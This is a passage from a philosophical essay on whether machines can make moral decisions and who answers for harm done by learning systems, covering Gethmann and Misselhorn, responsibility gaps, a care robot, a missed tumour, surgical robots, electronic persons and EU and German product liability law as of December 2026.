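### Delegating a moral decision

After reviewing the literature on artificial moral agents, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) suggested that philosophers should spend less time on whether machines really are such agents and more on how far machines should be involved in practices that normally presuppose moral agency, such as ascribing responsibility. This is a helpful way to approach the disagreement between Gethmann and Misselhorn.

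Misselhorn holds that agency comes in degrees. She classifies agents by their intelligence and autonomy. Autonomy here means operating without outside intervention, rather than setting one's own ends, as it does for Kant. She counts a chess program as an agent because it registers the position, works out the legal moves and chooses one that serves the goal of winning, but she does not count it as a moral agent. A machine is a moral agent in her functional sense if it handles moral information in a similar way. For example, it has to recognise that a patient's refusal matters and respond for that reason, rather than just happen to do the right thing.

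Critics object that the programmers are the ones who decide. Misselhorn replies that the programmers cannot predict the program's next move and would lose if they played against it. She concedes that the software still determines every move. But if determinism is true, something similar holds for human beings, and she does not think this would stop them from being agents.

Misselhorn requires the program's moves to suit a goal as well as to be unpredictable. Gethmann could ask whose goal it is, since people wanted a program that wins at chess and it is not obvious that the program wants anything. This would be a better reply than saying that nobody can predict a roulette wheel either, because a roulette wheel has no goal.

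Misselhorn partly accepts this. She imagines a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. If humanity died out while the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, because there would be nobody to interpret the pixels on its screen. The last human being, however, would still be a moral agent. Gethmann can explain this difference, because the last human could still examine her own conscience with nobody there to observe her.

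The two also agree that machines bear no responsibility. Misselhorn names free will, causality, intention and knowledge as conditions for it, and says that machines do not meet all of them. So when she calls a program an agent and Gethmann refuses to, they may still have much the same view of the program. Their real disagreement is over her claim that people can delegate moral decisions to machines, though not the responsibility for them.

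Delegating a task usually passes on the duty to answer for it. If the head of a hospital ward delegates the rota to a deputy, the deputy can refuse, but if she accepts, she has to explain why someone worked three nights in a row. For Gethmann, deciding means weighing reasons and acting on what follows from them, which a device cannot do. If the head of the ward uses a program for the rota, she is therefore not delegating a decision but deciding to accept whatever the program produces, and she has to answer for that.

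Misselhorn also sets limits to delegation. Her main argument concerns autonomous weapons. She argues that even if killing in war is sometimes permissible, soldiers have no moral duty to kill. Because killing is at most permitted, somebody has to decide in each situation whether to do it and has to take responsibility for that decision, which a machine cannot take.

Gethmann could agree with each step, but the argument rules out more than Misselhorn wants. Most everyday choices are permissible but not obligatory, including many she would leave to machines. If every such choice required a responsible human being, people could delegate little to machines. The case against machines in war must therefore rest partly on the fact that lives are at stake, and not only on the absence of a duty to kill.

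### The care robot and the refused tablet

Suppose a robot looks after an eighty-year-old woman who lives alone and has a clear mind. In the evening it reminds her to take her blood pressure tablet. She refuses because the tablets make her dizzy. The robot can remind her again, leave her in peace or tell her daughter.

For Misselhorn this is a moral decision, since the robot has to weigh the woman's self-determination against the risk to her health. She wants care systems to weigh such values by the individual user's standards. They are suitable only for people who can still make basic decisions about their lives, and everyone should be free to refuse care by a machine. If the woman has always put her independence before her health, the robot should probably drop the matter.

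In Gethmann's view, the robot doesn't decide anything. The doctor decided to prescribe the tablets, the manufacturer decided how often the robot may repeat a reminder, and the woman decided how much weight the robot should give her privacy. If the robot pesters her all evening, she can reproach the manufacturer. If it accepts her refusals for months and she has a stroke, her daughter will want an explanation from the manufacturer, the doctor and perhaps herself, but nobody will expect one from the robot.

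Gethmann's account fits what happens afterwards but leaves out part of what happens that evening. The dizziness might mean the dose is too high, and even a very independent woman might want her doctor to know that. A robot that runs on a language model could make this connection and offer to call the surgery, although nobody had planned for the situation. If Gethmann says the robot merely applied what people had laid down, then "applying" includes something we would call judgement in a nurse.

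The woman could also persuade a nurse, who would then have to defend her decision to the doctor the next morning. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn 2022), a survey of the field, mentions a Kantian argument for why this matters. On this argument, morality may be a practice in which people give reasons to one another, and machines cannot really take part in it. Delegating moral decisions to them would then violate the practice, however rarely it happened. This is very close to Gethmann's view, although Misselhorn presents it as a concern about artificial moral agents and not as proof that there are none.

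In most situations, Gethmann and Misselhorn could accept the same robot, one that would explain the risk, respect the refusal and never hide the tablet in the woman's food. They would differ over unforeseen situations. Gethmann would have good reason to require the robot to consult a human, because on his view only an author can weigh the reasons. Misselhorn could let the robot decide as long as nobody's life depended on it.

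That condition is difficult to apply to medicines. Missing one blood pressure tablet is rarely dangerous, but someone with type 1 diabetes who refuses all insulin may die within days. Misselhorn would also want a human to decide here. Yet the robot already overrides the patient's self-determination if it calls the daughter against the patient's express wish, and the patient may die if it doesn't. The patient and her doctor would have to agree beforehand on what the robot should do, and the doctor would then have to answer for having relied on it.

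## Who answers for harm done by learning machines

Sometimes a machine does harm even though everyone had good reasons to rely on it. On Gethmann's theory, the machine cannot be responsible, but this does not mean that some human must be. In the same way, nobody is responsible for the wine that the startled dinner guest spilled.

Gethmann's claim that responsibility stays with human actors therefore commits him only to the view that whoever is responsible is a person or a group of people. It leaves open whether anyone is responsible in a given case, who that is and how much blame they deserve.

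The recommendations in the 2022 book, made by all eight members of the working group, add some detail on this for research. The group advises researchers to keep seeing themselves as the originators of research, and asks every project that uses AI to include someone with computing expertise and to decide how far to use the system. Gethmann and his colleagues want these steps to keep researchers from becoming careless with systems they only partly understand.

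These duties apply before anything goes wrong. The group also warns that an overly simple view of AI as a tool is misleading, because learning systems are hard to control. This warning is hard to reconcile with Gethmann's own chapter, which treats AI devices as instruments. Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, the group's lawyer, ends her chapter with the open question of how people can prove errors and establish liability for them.

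### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine can do this, and so can a user who follows the manual. But a learning machine may change how it works while in use, so neither its maker nor its user can foresee or control everything it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gaps.

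Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020), in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI*, mention one of Matthias's examples, a lift that studies the traffic in a building and alters its own algorithms to shorten waiting times. Nobody can predict which floor it will wait on tomorrow. But the manufacturer can make sure the doors never open between floors, and is to blame if they do. People can often foresee the kind of harm a machine might do without foreseeing the particular event, just as a dog's owner knows that dogs bite. Matthias's argument holds only where people lacked even this general foresight, or had it and took every reasonable precaution.

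### A missed tumour

In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the Düsseldorf philosopher Susanne Hahn lists the conditions for correctly holding a person responsible for harm. Her example is a man who pushes a flower pot down and injures someone. She also asks who is responsible when a computer makes a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose a hospital has bought an image-recognition program after proper tests. The program rates a shadow on a woman's lung as harmless, and the radiologist sees no reason to disagree. A year later it turns out to have been a tumour. Hahn does not go through her conditions for such a case, but one can reconstruct the result:

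- Causation: the radiologist's report contributed to the delay in treatment, and so did the work of the people who built the program.
- Duty: the radiologist has to examine scans carefully, and the manufacturer has to test the program. It is less clear what the people who labelled the training images owed this patient.
- Breach of duty: this depends on the standard of care. If the program finds more tumours than most radiologists do, careful practice may even require using it.
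- Intention: nobody wanted to miss the tumour.
- Knowledge: the radiologist and the manufacturer knew that the program misses some tumours, but they had no way of knowing that it would miss this one.
- No justification: the radiologist needs one only if she breached a duty.
- Capacity for guilt: the radiologist has it, but on Gethmann's theory the program does not.

Hahn concludes that the classical concept of responsibility does not apply to such cases and that gaps in responsibility arise. But her conditions produce gaps too easily, because they require intention. By that standard, even a radiologist who overlooked an obvious tumour while checking her phone would not be responsible. If negligence also counts, many of the gaps disappear. A radiologist who never looked at the scan is responsible, and so is a hospital that tested the program on adults and then used it on children.

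Harm can also occur when everyone was careful. Radiologists missed tumours through no fault of their own long before there were computers, but neural networks change how much the doctor can explain. Hahn compares them with a simple scorecard for heart disease. A 45-year-old woman starts with 350 points, gets 7 for her age and 5 for alcohol, and loses 4 for being female. Her total of 358 corresponds to a risk of 0.37 per cent, and her doctor can check every step. A neural network usually provides no such breakdown. A radiologist who uses one can give reasons for trusting the program, but she may have none for its result on a particular scan.

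Spiecker genannt Döhmann adds that machine decisions often look more competent and objective than human ones, so people who depart from them have to justify it. A radiologist who overrides the program therefore takes a greater personal risk than one who follows it, even if her judgement is just as good.

Hahn's heart example suggests that whoever decides how many people to invite for a check-up may also be responsible for harm. It uses the records of 500,000 people, 30,000 of whom developed heart disease within five years. By inviting the 5 per cent of the population at highest risk, doctors would reach 62 per cent of those who will fall ill. Whoever chose that cut-off could know that doctors would miss the other 38 per cent. Nobody intended any particular patient to go without a check-up, but patients can still ask why the programme did not invite 10 per cent.

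### A cut that nobody controlled

Surgeons may one day have even less influence over a machine's mistakes. In *Verantwortungslose Maschinen?*, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide start with today's da Vinci surgical system, which only carries out the surgeon's decisions. It has malfunctioned thousands of times, but they do not count these cases as responsibility gaps because technical failures or operating errors caused them.

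They then imagine a robot that has learned from records of earlier operations to compensate for the patient's breathing. It determines itself when, how far and in which direction to move the instruments, which allows surgeons to remove tumours close to large blood vessels. During one operation it injures an artery. The surgeon could not have predicted or corrected the movement, and the manufacturer had not specified it. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide conclude that perhaps neither is morally responsible, in which case the injury would be like damage from a tornado passing through the operating theatre.

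This seems right about the movement, but the surgeon also decided to use a robot whose movements she could not correct, and she has to give reasons for that decision. If the operation was the patient's best chance, her reasons are good and she deserves no blame, as with any known complication of a well-performed operation. The manufacturer also has to explain why the robot could cut so close to an artery. So there may be nobody to blame, but the surgeon and the manufacturer still owe the patient an explanation.

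### Taking responsibility on

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide propose a similar way to narrow the gap. People can take on responsibility as well as have it ascribed to them. Parents apologise for a window their child has broken, even if they could not have prevented it. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide argue that doctors have a comparable duty because their profession commits them to the patient's welfare. After the injury, the surgeon should apologise, help to find out what happened and warn colleagues. If she walks away instead, people can blame her for that, though not for the injury.

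Following the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide limit this to people who were close to the event and played a relevant part in it. A programmer may have played an important part but was far from the operating table, while the surgeon meets both conditions.

The proposal fits Gethmann's theory well. Someone who says "I will answer for what this robot does" commits herself, much like someone who promises to visit tomorrow. She is the author of that commitment, though not of the robot's movements, and others can hold her to it. The arrangement would be unfair if she had no choice, since a promise made without choice counts for little. A hospital could use such commitments to shift the burden onto junior staff. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide themselves cite research showing that people tend to blame whoever operates a machine or stands near it.

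Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, looks for the responsible person among those who supervise the machine. He regards a self-driving car as a limited kind of agent that pursues goals set by people, under their authority. Responsibility lies mainly with the driver if the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, and mainly with the manufacturer if it monitors the cars and updates their software.

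Ranisch and Haltaufderheide object that Nyholm does not explain how to divide responsibility between human and machine. Gethmann would not need to divide it, because he would assign none to the machine. He would reject the word "agent" for machines but could accept Nyholm's advice to look at who is in charge. That advice helps less with the surgical robot, whose supervisor cannot intervene in time.

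Janina Loh, who works on robot ethics, proposes "responsibility networks" for cases where no single person can carry the whole responsibility. With self-driving cars, for example, manufacturers, programmers, owners and lawmakers might each have a share. Gethmann can allow this as long as the members are people or groups of people. But a surgical robot may have one firm's hardware, another's software and training data from several more, so each firm can blame the others.

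Courts have sometimes solved this problem by not requiring control. Spiecker genannt Döhmann describes a 2018 judgment in which the European Court of Justice held a partner jointly responsible for unlawful data processing because it benefited, even though it had no practical means of influencing the processing. On Gethmann's theory, benefiting from something can be a fair reason to make someone share the costs, even though it does not make them its author.

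The more recent German debate also favours shared responsibility. In *Introduction*, Buddeberg and Molnár-Gábor (2026) present four articles in the journal *Analyse & Kritik* from a research network on AI and responsibility. Like Gethmann, they hold that ascribing responsibility remains a matter for humans. The network set out to define duties of care for those who use AI. In a single-authored article, Buddeberg argues that people share a responsibility to examine whether AI systems are just and to counteract injustices. Gethmann could easily agree, because this is a duty to ask for reasons and to give them.

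Cordula Kropp and Tobias Renner go further in the same issue. Using a medical example, they argue that responsibility arises in the relations within networks of humans and machines and should not be attributed to individual actors. Gethmann cannot accept this. A patient who wants to know why a treatment failed needs somebody who can reply, which a relation cannot do.

### Electronic persons

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be liable for the damage they cause. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would pay into a fund for the victims.

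Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reject the idea. They argue mainly against a later book by Matthias, who holds that even a chess program has intentions, responds to reasons and has wishes about its own wishes. They reply that talk of what the program "wants" may be only a convenient metaphor, and that its reasons come from its designers. They also accuse Matthias of confusing wishes about wishes with wishes for a means to an end. Someone who wants to take a plane because he wants to reach Hamburg quickly is wishing for a means. An addict has a wish about a wish when he wants a drug but wishes that this desire would not guide his actions.

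Their argument that weighing reasons cannot be a mechanical process also fails, because it relies on the false claim that no algorithm can prove every logical truth of first-order logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every such truth has a formal proof, so a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of each one. No program can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is a logical truth, but there is no evidence that people can either.

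Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin hold that responsibility requires the ability to set one's own goals. A nurse who is tired of the health system can decide to retrain as a gardener, whereas a care robot can at most choose the means to a goal that others have given it. Gethmann makes a similar point about autonomy, but they are more cautious. They expect machines to lack this ability for the foreseeable future but do not rule out that some may have it in the distant future.

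Their best argument against electronic persons, which does not depend on any of this, is that a robot has no money of its own. People have to fill the fund in any case, and lawmakers can set one up without declaring the robot a person. Defenders might point out that companies are legal persons too, but a company has directors who can explain its decisions, while an electronic person would have nobody to speak for it except the people whom the new status was meant to relieve. Gethmann only mentions the legal debate in his chapter. His theory allows the fund but does not support the idea that the robot would answer for anything.

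The German Ethics Council took a similar position. In *Robotik für gute Pflege* (2020), published while Gethmann was a member, it welcomed robots as an aid to care but opposed using them to replace human relationships or against the will of those receiving care. *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), published after he had left, is closer to his theory. There the Council attributes responsibility only to human beings and asks whether a given use of AI extends or diminishes human authorship. The Council's support is not entirely independent, because Nida-Rümelin was by then its vice-chair.

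### The law in December 2026

The electronic person has not become part of EU law. The Commission never proposed it, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

The Commission tried another approach in September 2022, when it proposed an AI Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but in certain cases courts would have presumed that this fault caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

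The Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and manufacturers have to pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were not at fault. Courts have to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. If the technology is so complex that a victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the harm, a court can presume either one, provided the victim shows that it is likely.

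Germany has to adapt its law by the same date. Under the government's bill of December 2025 for a new Product Liability Act, a manufacturer still does not have to pay if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. Manufacturers of learning systems may try to use this defence, but it will be hard to argue that nobody could have known such systems make mistakes.

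The woman with the missed tumour might still receive no compensation. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a program to find every tumour. If the program performed as well as the manufacturer had stated and the radiologist was careful, probably neither has to pay.

Hahn recalls that lawmakers in the nineteenth century faced a similar problem with steam engines. They set rules for building boilers, assigned duties to particular people and introduced liability without fault. Under the Prussian Railway Act of 1838, a railway company had to pay for all damage caused by its transport unless the victim was at fault or the cause was an unavoidable external accident. The company could not use the inherent danger of railways as an excuse.

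Lawmakers could apply the same rule to hospitals that use autonomous surgical robots. If a robot injured a patient's artery, she would receive compensation without having to prove a defect or identify a person at fault, and the surgeon would still owe her an explanation.
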